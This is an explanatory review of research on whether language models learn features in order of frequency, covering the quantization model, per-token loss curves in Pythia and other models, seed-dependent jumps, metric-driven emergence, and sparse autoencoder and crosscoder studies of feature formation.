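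Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies, as measured by both training loss and accuracy on unseen pairs. Within a run, models learned tasks in order of frequency, with the most frequent first. This order included two tasks that occur naturally in the text, adding two numbers below 100 and giving a larger number after "it has increased from" and a first number. Only the larger models generalized on modular addition, and only at higher frequencies. They memorized the training pairs first and learned the rule later, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

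Huang and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the point where they predicted general text equally well. When the comparison task had a frequency between 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, models of all sizes had roughly the same loss on it, so the larger models' only advantage was that they learned faster. At a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, the smaller models' loss on the task leveled off, at a different value for each size, while the larger models continued to improve. Larger models also had a lower loss on the task for the same amount of computing.

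The researchers also repeated the spacing experiment, inserting N examples every N batches, with N ranging from 1 to 100. Losses were almost identical for short gaps and higher for longer ones. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models retained more of the resulting improvement.

### Features and gradients inside the models

The feature needed for the comparison task is the order of the 100 tokens. Huang and colleagues found that a model that had learned the task represented this order along a single direction after its first layer. When they replaced one token's value along that direction with another's, the answer changed accordingly in 96% of cases, so the model uses this direction to answer. They then measured how well a linear regression could recover the order from each model's internal activity.

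For modular addition, trained networks often represent numbers as a set of waves that repeat at different rates. The researchers counted each wave that explained more than twice as much of the variation as it would if all the waves were equally strong. On both tasks, larger models and higher task frequencies produced more of the relevant features, and sooner. To test the effect of model size, the researchers used a task frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ for the comparison task but 7.8 × 10⁻³, over 3,000 times higher, for addition. This suggests that the two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, which also affects learning.

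To look for interference, Huang and colleagues selected the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the comparison task. They computed the direction in which training on all 10,000 pairs would move these neurons, then measured its cosine similarity with the gradient of each training batch. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles.

On batches with inserted examples, the gradient's similarity to the task's direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 for the 300-million-parameter model. For the 20-million-parameter model it varied widely, mostly because of the ordinary text in the batch. The gradient from that text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model, while in the 1-billion-parameter model its average similarity was close to zero, with a spread of 0.02.

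Part of this difference follows from geometry, because random directions are closer to right angles when there are more dimensions. Each of these neurons has 2,048 inputs in the larger model and 192 in the smaller, which would make chance similarities about 3 times smaller in the larger model if both had the same number of neurons. That could itself be one way width helps. The sign is also a problem for the interpretation, because a positive similarity means that ordinary text pushes the neurons toward the task, not away from it. The measurement shows that ordinary text disturbs the small model's task neurons, but the spacing experiments are better evidence that it erases what they have learned.

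Other design choices limit how far the OLMo results generalize. The inserted tasks have nothing in common with the rest of the text, whereas a rare natural skill may reuse features the model has already learned for common skills. The researchers varied complexity systematically only in the regression tasks. They also used the same learning-rate schedule for every model size, and a different one might have suited the small models better.

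Huang and colleagues say that they did not test over-trained language models, which see far more text than is optimal for their size. But by that definition, their small models were already heavily over-trained. In a run of 210 billion tokens, the 20-million-parameter model sees over 7,000 tokens per parameter, while Besiroglu and colleagues found about 20 to be optimal. Examples of the rarest tasks were still scarce, so the OLMo runs cannot show what a small model would do after unlimited exposure to them.

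### Slow learning, limited room or forgetting?

The main rival explanation is that larger models are more sample-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), as recounted in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), found that larger models need fewer tokens and fewer training steps to reach a given loss. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) applies this idea to facts by counting how often each one appeared in a training corpus and testing several language models trained on it. Model size made little difference for frequent facts and more for rare ones, which the paper interprets as a difference in sample efficiency.

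Their result fits either explanation, because the two differ mainly in what happens after more training. If small models are only slower, they should eventually catch up, but in the regression tasks they had not done so even after a million steps. The biography experiments by Gu and colleagues provide independent evidence from language models. Much longer training hardly helped a 70-million-parameter model, and a 410-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing after about 200 exposures to each biography.

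Gu and colleagues found similar jumps from failure to success when models learned a rule instead of memorizing facts. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of how to calculate the slope between two points. They mixed the collection into ordinary web text. Models learned the calculation only above a critical size, and a 70-million-parameter model learned it only when the collection made up a large enough share of the text.

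Each feature in the regression experiments fits in a narrow network on its own, so those results are not explained by small networks being unable to represent a task at all. This lack of expressivity is harder to rule out for modular addition in OLMo, where only the larger models generalized. Width may also help from the start of training. Huang and colleagues discuss earlier work by Edelman and colleagues, who found that a wider network is more likely to begin with some neurons already aligned with a task's features, which could let it learn the task from fewer examples.

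Limited capacity is harder to separate from forgetting. Gu and colleagues explain their results solely by how models allocate capacity, as in a knapsack problem, whereas Huang and colleagues add that common tasks erase progress on rare ones. The effect of spacing supports forgetting as a second cause. But the smaller OLMo models leveled off on the comparison task even with one example in every batch, which left no gaps between examples. Long gaps therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and competition within each update or a lack of capacity must also play a part. Forgetting and limited capacity may be closely linked. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marek and colleagues, who found that models forget earlier tasks when they have little capacity left.

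There is separate evidence that interference slows training and that size reduces it. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models of 14 to 472 million parameters and found that improvement slows abruptly early in training. They measured how far the changes in loss on different tokens cancel out:

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓ_i| / Σ |Δℓ_i|

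Here Δℓ_i is the change in loss on token i over some period of training. D is 0 if every token improves and approaches 1 as improvements on some tokens and setbacks on others balance. During the slowdown, D rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, for every 52.5 units that the loss falls on some tokens, it rises 47.5 on others. The rise in D slowed overall improvement about tenfold, while the shrinking of the changes on individual tokens slowed it only 1.5-fold.

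Larger models had less cancellation after the slowdown and improved faster. Yet Mircea and colleagues found that conflict between the gradients of different tokens, averaged over all parameters, was higher in larger models. They suggest that larger models still do better because more of their parameters have little conflict, which leaves more directions that improve many tokens at once. They did not sort tokens by how rare the relevant features are, so their results support interference in general but do not show whether common features are learned at the expense of rare ones.

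## What do the losses of individual tokens show?

In the parity experiments, the researchers knew which tasks there were to learn and how often each came up. For natural text, they can only follow a language model's loss on each token across checkpoints or model sizes. If the model learns discrete features in order of frequency, these losses should fall in separate steps, starting with the tokens that depend on common features.

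### Seven sizes of Pythia

Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large text collection. The models had 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into vectors and back. The researchers estimated the exponent of 0.083 from the six smaller models because the largest did not fit the trend.

The losses of individual tokens do not cluster around two values, as they would if every token depended on one quantum and every quantum lowered the loss from the same b to the same a. Losses near zero are by far the most common, and larger models reach them on more tokens, but these tokens add almost nothing to the mean. Most of the mean comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, where the model gives the right token a probability between 1/32 and roughly 1/1,000.

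The missing second peak rules out only the simplest version of the quanta model, since quanta could have different starting and final losses. A high loss on one token at one model size also doesn't show whether the model lacks a feature or the token is unpredictable for any model.

Michaud and colleagues then tracked the loss on individual tokens across the seven model sizes. On most tokens, the loss fell across several sizes, but on some it dropped between two neighboring sizes and barely changed elsewhere. Neighboring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so a gradual improvement that fit between two of them would look like a sudden drop.

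### One quantum or many

The researchers borrowed two terms from genetics to describe the difference. A monogenic token depends on a single quantum, so its loss drops once. A polygenic token depends on several, each of which improves the prediction a little.

Suppose a token depends on four quanta, and each one doubles the probability of the right answer. If the probability starts at 1/32, the loss falls from 5 bits to 1 bit in four steps of 1 bit each. If each of four successively larger models learns one more of these quanta, the token's loss appears to decline smoothly with model size.

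Sharp drops in a token's loss are evidence for quanta, but smooth curves are not evidence against them, because the polygenic explanation can treat any falling curve as the sum of separate steps. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Testing the polygenic explanation requires a way to find the separate steps inside a smooth curve.

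Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps by splitting up the loss on each token. Training moves all the parameters at once, but any such move is a sum of moves along separate directions. To a first approximation, the change in the loss on token x is

Δℓ(x) ≈ Σ_b (b · ∇ℓ(x)) (b · Δθ)

Here b runs over the chosen directions, ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss on x, and Δθ is the change in the parameters. Each term multiplies the slope of the token's loss in one direction by the distance moved in that direction. Summing the term for one direction over all of training gives the part of the token's improvement that came from that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss surface curved most at successive checkpoints and added a correction for this curvature. For each direction, they then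 grouped tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

They tested the method on a network of 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The network learned the digits of the answer at clearly different times, so grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions. It did not recover a skill that cuts across positions, carrying a 1 from the previous digit:

| How the researchers split the loss | Largest share of carry tokens in any group | Groups with a "hidden breakthrough" |
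|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 51% | 0% |
| By single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| By direction | 97% | 36% |

In a model of 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, many groups of tokens matched grammatical constructions. Along some directions, the loss on one group fell while the loss on another rose. Along one direction, the loss moved in opposite ways for noun phrases that rename the noun before them and for phrases that look similar, such as items in a list. The falls were generally larger than the rises. Such a change affects the mean loss only by the difference between the fall and the rise, so counting only the tokens it improves would overstate its importance.

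This is good evidence that a smooth token curve can contain separate events that happen at different times, but weaker evidence that those events are abrupt. By the paper's definition, a group has a hidden breakthrough if the strongest bend in its curves comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has flattened out. Even a gentle curve has a strongest bend, so a group can meet this definition without changing abruptly. Kangaslahti and colleagues also note that one direction could still mix several concepts and that they tested only small models. They did not measure how often each skill was used, so their results don't bear on the order of learning.

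### Drops that depend on the random seed

A number called the random seed determines a network's random starting parameters and how its training text is shuffled. Michaud and colleagues had only one run for each model size, and they warned that some of the sharp drops could be noise. In his January 2026 essay, Eric Michaud checked this with runs from different seeds and found that many of the apparently sharp drops depended on the seed. A sudden drop between two sizes in a single family of models is therefore poor evidence that the extra size caused it.

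The mean loss on a token can fall smoothly as models get larger even if learning is sudden. Suppose a model has a loss of 1 bit on the token if it knows the feature behind it, and 8 bits if it doesn't. If the chance of knowing the feature rises from 10% to 90% over several model sizes, the mean loss over many seeds falls smoothly from 7.3 to 1.7 bits, although each model's loss is either 1 or 8 bits. Michaud and colleagues had suggested checking whether the mean across seeds falls smoothly. Since that can happen whether learning is gradual or sudden, the test has to measure how the separate runs are spread around the mean.

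Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked at this spread for whole tasks. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size. The split appeared abruptly, once the networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most runs at that size still did badly. With only one run per size, a task can therefore look impossible for small networks that sometimes learn it.

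They found similar splits in language models. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on mixes of news text and multiple-choice questions, 80 times for each mix. When questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or more.

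The runs' losses on the answers also fell into separate clusters, so scoring answers as right or wrong did not cause the split. The distribution of ordinary training loss across the same runs had a single, smooth peak. Models that differ sharply in one skill can therefore have nearly the same mean loss.

Zhao and colleagues chose tasks on which performance tends to jump, and they tested the addition networks on longer numbers than the networks had trained on. Their results show that all-or-nothing learning happens, but not that networks learn most tokens of ordinary text that way. The results also suggest that near the limit of what a network can hold, a feature's importance rank may determine its chance of being learned, while luck decides whether it is learned in a particular case. Nam and colleagues saw the same thing in a few of their parity runs.

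### Does the metric create the jumps?

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023. They argued that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025), whereas continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change.

For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The score seems to jump, although the accuracy per token rose gradually.

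This objection does not apply to the loss on a single token, because that loss is continuous and involves no chain of tokens. The logarithm in the loss also does not turn steady progress into a plateau followed by a drop. If the network's internal score for the right token rises steadily relative to the alternatives, the loss falls steadily from the start and flattens only as it approaches zero.

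Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is harder to apply to multiple-choice questions than to long answers, because the answer is a single letter. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. On all three measures, clear improvement began only after the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where changing the metric does not remove the jump in performance, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. According to Zhao and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues found that 8% of the datasets with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench,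 a large collection of tests, still had those jumps after the metric was changed.

A jump in a model's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of when the model learned the facts in the questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute such jumps to the answer format. A model may know a fact before it can reply with the matching letter, and learning to reply that way helps on thousands of questions at once. The jump would then reflect a real and widely used skill, but not the one the test is supposed to measure.

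In the parity experiments, the mean loss fell smoothly while the loss on each task dropped suddenly. So if a model's score on a benchmark with many different questions improves smoothly, that is not evidence that the model learned each answer gradually.

### Sorting tokens by their gradients

Whether learning is sharp or gradual, the quantization model also requires that how often features are used follow a power law. To check this, Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 tokens, grouping those whose gradients point in similar directions because the language model probably uses the same internal mechanisms for them.

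The method takes a lot of compute, so they used only the smallest Pythia model. They selected tokens to which it gave a probability of more than 90%, and left out those it could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. When they sorted the tokens into 400 groups, most groups contained a single token predicted in many contexts, usually for the same reason. Some groups were more abstract, such as one in which the model continued numbered sequences, whatever the next number was.

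They repeated the clustering with different numbers of groups, plotted group size against rank each time, and measured the slope of the outer edge of all the curves between ranks 100 and 1,000. The slope was −1.24, while the slope expected from the exponent of 0.083 is −1.08.

They also tested the method on cases where they knew the true slope. On the parity task, the true slope was −1.4 and the method gave about −1.1. On artificial clusters made of random vectors, its errors were around 0.2. The error on the parity task, 0.3, is almost twice the gap between −1.24 and −1.08, so the agreement between those two values for language means little. If the method flattened the curve for language as much as it did for parity, the true slope would be about −1.5, although the bias may differ.

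The sample was also small for this purpose. If the model had learned 1,000 skills and their use frequencies followed the predicted power law, the rarest skill would account for only about one token in 10,000. The sizes of the groups for the rarest skills depend heavily on chance and on how the clustering method divides leftover tokens.

The result supports the view that a few skills are used very often and many are used rarely. It can't determine the exponent precisely, and it gives no information about the order in which skills are learned. All the tokens came from a single finished model that already predicted them well, so any feature that only larger models learn was missing.

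### Learning times in larger models

Wang and colleagues trained their models on a mix of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The S-shaped curve that they fitted to the loss on token i has the form

ℓ_i(a) ≈ c_i + d_i [1 − σ(λ_i (a − τ_i))]

Here a is the number of training steps, the amount of text or the size of the model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss starts near c_i + d_i and ends near c_i, so d_i is the size of the drop. λ_i is the sharpness of the drop, and τ_i is the learning time. The drop goes from 10% to 90% complete as a increases by about 4.4/λ_i.

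The formula uses *a* rather than its logarithm, which affects which drops count as sudden. During a drop that takes 5,000 steps, the number of completed training steps grows by 67% if the drop is centered at step 10,000, but by only 5% if it is centered at step 100,000. The later drop would therefore look far steeper on a logarithmic axis.

Wang and colleagues sorted tokens into 40 bins by learning time, aligned the drops in loss at their centers and averaged them within each bin. The average drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late in training. This result is closer to the domino effect, in which finishing a common task lets the network learn a rarer one at full speed. The solvable parity model instead predicts that later drops last proportionally longer.

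The fits are too loose to decide between these accounts. The losses of single tokens are noisy, and Wang and colleagues use the S-curve as a convenient way to locate the main drop, without claiming that tokens follow it exactly. The S-curve also has only one drop, so it assigns a single learning time even to a token that improved in several stages. Although S-curves fit well, the fits therefore don't show how many tokens are monogenic.

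In the examples that Wang and colleagues present, the loss on a given token fell at a similar point in training across three runs with different seeds. This does not contradict Michaud's finding about seeds. He looked at drops in loss between models of different sizes, while these examples show drops during the training of models of one size.

### Why the mean loss slows down

The mean loss falls more and more slowly during training. Either each token improves less or more gradually as time goes on, or fewer tokens are improving at any given moment. To find out which, Wang and colleagues replaced every token's own drop with the same average drop and kept only the learning times. If p(τ) is the share of tokens with learning time τ, and g is the average rate of improvement around that time, the loss should fall at the rate

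−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ

This closely matched the measured rate, whether a stood for training steps, the amount of text or model size. The slowdown therefore comes mostly from the falling number of tokens learned at each point. The researchers repeated the analysis on networks of 19 million parameters with different training texts and tokenizers (the programs that divide text into tokens), and the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the rate.

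The match is less impressive than it looks, because the learning times were derived from the same token losses that make up the mean. If the mean loss falls as a^−α and every token improves in much the same way, the number of tokens learned per step has to fall roughly as a^−(α+1), whatever determines their order. The range of model sizes was also narrow for identifying a power law, since the largest model used only 12 times as much computation per token as the smallest.

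### Do the tokens learned early contribute more?

Most of the fall in loss comes early because the model learns more tokens then. There is little sign that the loss on each of those tokens falls further than the loss on tokens learned later. In a synthetic arithmetic task, Wang and colleagues found no strong relation between how far a token's loss drops and when the model learns it. They did not report this comparison for individual tokens in natural text, but they compared seven kinds of text. The median drop for each kind was within 5% of the overall median, although the model learned some kinds much later than others. Code had the latest average learning time and the largest median drop.

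This suggests that how much a feature reduces the loss each time it is used has little to do with when a model learns it. If early features reduce the total loss more, it must be because the model uses them more often, which is an assumption of the quantization model.

But the times at which a model learns individual tokens don't show how many features it learned. If it learns 1,000 tokens of a test text in the same stretch of training, they could all depend on one feature that contributes a lot, or each could depend on a different feature that contributes a little. To rank features by contribution, researchers would have to know which tokens depend on the same feature, which the gradient clusters were meant to reveal.

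Wang and colleagues compared when the model learned each token with how often that token occurs in the training text. On average, the model learned common tokens earlier, and this trend held across the whole range of frequencies with small fluctuations. This agrees with the predicted order, but the frequency of a token is only a rough substitute for the frequency of a feature. For example, the word "of" is common, but predicting it in a particular legal phrase may require rare knowledge.

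Tokens that needed more context also took longer to learn. The researchers measured the context needed as the shortest stretch of preceding text that gave 90% of the predictive performance of the full context. Rare tokens may well need more context than common ones, and the paper does not separate the effect of rarity from that of context.

### Changing what the model sees

The arithmetic task provides a cleaner test, because Wang and colleagues controlled how common each kind of example was. A network had to work out expressions of 10 different lengths, all equally common, and the answer was always one of 23 values. A network that guesses has a loss of about 4.5 bits on every answer, and one that has learned the task has a loss near zero, so each length could contribute the same amount to the mean loss. The network still learned the lengths strictly from shortest to longest, which neither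 frequency nor loss contribution can explain.

They then trained a second network on a mix in which short expressions were much more common. For the 5,955 test examples that both networks learned during the measured period, the two learning orders had a correlation of 0.87. The orders agreed more closely for examples learned early than for those learned late. The broad order stayed the same despite a large change in frequencies, though this change favored the examples that were already easiest.

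For natural text, Wang and colleagues used learning times to choose training data. They measured the learning times of 1 billion tokens with a 290-million-parameter model, then ranked passages by the share of their tokens that the model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They continued training from step 2,000 on a mix with more of the high-ranking passages. The loss on the validation text, which kept the original mix, fell 11% faster.

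The gain shows that learning times from one run help to predict what a model is about to learn in another, but it is not evidence for steps. In a separate experiment, the researchers sped up training by about 12% by fitting a smooth power law to the loss on each passage and using the fits to choose passages.

In the arithmetic task, extra copies of examples helped most when the network was about to learn those examples anyway. The researchers tested this by resuming training from three points in a run and shifting 10 percentage points of the training mix from examples the network had learned very early to examples with a chosen learning time. In the best cases, the network reached a target loss 2.3, 3.4 and 5.6 times as fast, with the largest gain late in training. The individual drops in loss came sooner but did not become larger or steeper.

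Adding extra copies of examples that the original run had learned much later made almost no difference over the next 10,000 steps. The researchers also gave random wrong answers to a batch of examples that the original run never learned. The batch made up 5% of the training data, but the network's progress hardly changed, so the correct answers had helped it no more than random ones at that stage.

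## Do features found inside models appear in order of frequency?

Researchers can look for the features behind a model's predictions by clustering tokens according to their gradients. They can also search the model's internal activity for recurring patterns, then record how often each pattern occurs and when it formed during training.

### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Single numbers in the list rarely match single features, because superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

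x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Here x is the activity on one token, b is a constant, d_i is a direction of length 1, and f_i(x) is the strength of that direction on this token. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalizes errors and the second penalizes activity, so most latents are inactive on any given token. To work out what a latent represents, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that one latent corresponds to one feature of the model.

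Researchers choose the dictionary size before training, which limits how rare a feature can be and still get its own latent. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work through the simplest case, where feature i is present on a fraction p_i of tokens. When it is present, the autoencoder's loss is 1 if the feature has no latent and only λ if it has one. A dictionary with N latents then has the lowest loss when they represent the N most common features. If p_i falls as i^−(α+1), the autoencoder's loss falls as N^−α, as in the quantization model but with latents in place of quanta.

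If researchers fit larger and larger dictionaries to one finished model, they should find its features from the most to the least common, even if the model learned them in the opposite order. The dictionary can also miss a feature that activates weakly but matters a great deal for predicting text, because the autoencoder's loss measures how well it reconstructs the model's activity, not how well the model predicts.

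### Rare chemical elements in larger dictionaries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Chemical elements that appeared frequently in the text almost always had a latent of their own, and those that appeared rarely did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements. The same was true of cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 names in each category.

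Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary were live. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This frequency is about one token in a million for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest.

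This relation to frequency is strikingly regular, but all three dictionaries describe the same network, so the result doesn't show what a larger model learns, or even everything this model had learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A model can also represent a rare concept by combining common features. For example, it can represent New York City by combining "large city that is not a capital" with "in New York State".

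The researchers had fitted the dictionaries to text much like the model's own training text, so they could not tell whether the frequencies in the training text or in the dictionaries' text mattered. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the frequencies in the dictionary's text matter. They prove that, under certain conditions, if a model's activity is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, a dictionary of limited size recovers the features most common in that text. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn whole passages into vectors. When they fitted dictionaries to five collections of text, any two dictionaries shared only 26% to 59% of their latents, although the models stayed the same. Chance explains part of the difference, since dictionaries that differ only in their random seed also contain partly different latents.

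### Following features through pretraining

To find the order in which a model learns features, researchers have to compare its checkpoints. This is hard when each checkpoint has its own dictionary, because they must then match the latents of one dictionary to those of the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls such matching error-prone, given the differences between seeds.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activity of many checkpoints at once. Each latent has a single strength on each token but a separate direction vector for each checkpoint. If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, the penalty on activity shrinks the latent's vector for that checkpoint to almost zero length. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

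They applied this method to 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some latents matched patterns that were present in the randomly initialized network and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and peaked at different later points. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. Most lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints.

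The features' shared starting point is hard to reconcile with the quantization model, in which rarer quanta take longer to learn. With α between 0.083 and 0.34, a network should have learned only 1% to 2.5% as many quanta by step 1,000 as by the end of training. But a feature that has begun to form may be far from fully learned, and features peaked at different times, so they could still have been learned in a long sequence.

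Ge and colleagues tested whether that sequence follows complexity. They had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. In the larger model, latents that respond to the preceding token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Latents that detect a repeated phrase and help continue it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

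Two other studies of Pythia models found a similar shift. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), detectors of particular tokens gave way to more general grammatical ones, even after accuracy had stopped improving. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) distinguishes latents for single tokens from latents for concepts and describes their development in three phases. We can't infer from either pattern whether more frequent features appear first, because a general grammatical feature may be active far more often than a detector for one word.

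Ge and colleagues did not compare when features formed with how often they were active or how much they lowered the mean loss. Their crosscoder would be poorly suited to the frequency comparison because its training penalizes latents that are active very often. Instead of effects on mean loss, they measured effects on three narrow tasks, including choosing the right verb after "The teachers near the desk". Removing a few dozen latents was enough to disrupt performance. Latents for plural nouns formed before those that mark the end of the phrase between the noun and the verb.

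The crosscoder study's best evidence about loss comes from the period before most latents formed. In that period, the model learned how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and its loss dropped close to the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. These regularities help predict almost every token, so learning them first is consistent with the model learning features in order of their contribution to reducing loss. However, they hardly appear in the crosscoder, so a list of its latents leaves out much of what lowered the loss most.

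### Comparing models of different sizes

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a dictionary to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model and checked which of its concepts were active in nine smaller models. Models with up to 160 million parameters activated fewer than 5% of the concepts, and the next largest model, with 410 million, activated about 95%.

A jump that large doesn't look like models gradually learning rarer and rarer features, and it may be an artifact of the study's design. The dictionary had only 512 latents, and exactly one could be active on each exam question. The researchers also had to rotate each smaller model's activity to line it up with the largest model's. If the alignment is poor, a small model's activity may fall closest to the same few latents on every question, whatever the model has learned. The dictionary was also fitted only to the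 largest model, so it can't reveal features that only smaller models have.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the alignment problem by fitting a separate dictionary to each of ten models, which range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Latents typically stayed active over longer stretches of text in larger models, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between model size and median persistence. One possible explanation in the paper is that larger models devote more of their features to long contexts.

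This suggests that the kind of feature changes with model size, but the design cannot show whether features become rarer. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents, with an average of 20 active per token. The researchers fixed both numbers in advance, so the average latent was active on about one token in 800 in every model.

### When one feature becomes several latents

A larger dictionary can contain rarer latents even if the model has no rarer features. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Five latents, for circle, square, red, blue and green, can describe any of six colored shapes with two active at a time. A dictionary with six latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "red circle", and needs only one active at a time. If all combinations are equally common, "red" is active on a third of the shapes and "red circle" on a sixth.

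In Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, an example of what researchers call feature splitting. Splitting did not account for all the new latents. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

Peng and colleagues found that latents are more stable across dictionary sizes than the idea of endless splitting suggests. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000. Some broad latents disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at still larger sizes alongside their more specific relatives. The team's theory predicts such returns if a suitable number of latents can be active at once.

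The theory also shows when a combined feature is a poor substitute for its parts. No single "red circle" direction can reproduce every mixture of redness and roundness if each can be faint or strong, but one direction is enough when each is either present or absent, and the proof that the original features are the only efficient dictionary doesn't apply in that case.

Good scores on the usual tests do not show that latents are the right units. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests.

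### When a feature is a curved surface

Some features may span more than one dimension. A model could represent the hour of the day as a point on a circle in two dimensions, with midnight next to both 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. An autoencoder has to cover the circle with several latents, each active on one arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath found that an autoencoder could keep lowering its loss slightly by covering a circle with more and narrower arcs. Extra latents may therefore go to a common feature like this one instead of to rare features.

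They treat the choice as an allocation problem. If feature i gets n_i latents, the autoencoder's loss is Σ p_i L_i(n_i), and the n_i must add up to N. Suppose every feature is a surface on which the loss falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, that number grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and an ever larger share of the latents goes to surfaces that the dictionary already covers. In a simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a surface, and β was much smaller than α. A dictionary of 100 million latents then found just 3 million features.

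Whether this happens depends on the shape of the surfaces. For points on hollow spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. With α = 0.34, a dictionary ten times as large would then capture about six times as many features. But when the points also varied in their distance from the center, as they would if a feature could be strong or faint, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. The researchers consider this case more realistic. They also found few near-duplicate directions in dictionaries for a Gemma-2 model, although there should be many if a large number of latents cover one surface.

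They could not settle the question because nobody knows the value of α. They tried to estimate it from how often the latents in the Gemma-2 dictionaries were active, which fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. They converted these slopes into an α of 0.5 to 0.7, which looks like a mistake, since a slope of −(α+1) would make α negative. The measured latent frequencies decline much more slowly than the quantization model requires for quanta. Splitting common features into several latents could cause this slower decline, so the slopes are weak evidence about the features themselves.

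### What could scaling add?

In his January 2026 essay, Eric Michaud describes three ways a larger model might differ from a smaller one. It might have more features, with the additional ones rarer. It might have about the same number of features, but different ones. Or it might gain mechanisms that are useful very often but hard to learn.

If the new features are rare, finding them will take very large dictionaries and a lot of text. For a feature used on one token in 40 million, researchers would need about 4 billion tokens to see it 100 times. A sample of 10 million tokens would miss it 78% of the time, so the test that Templeton and colleagues used would probably count the feature's latent as dead. Searching passages that the larger model predicts much better than the smaller one would be more efficient than sampling text at random.

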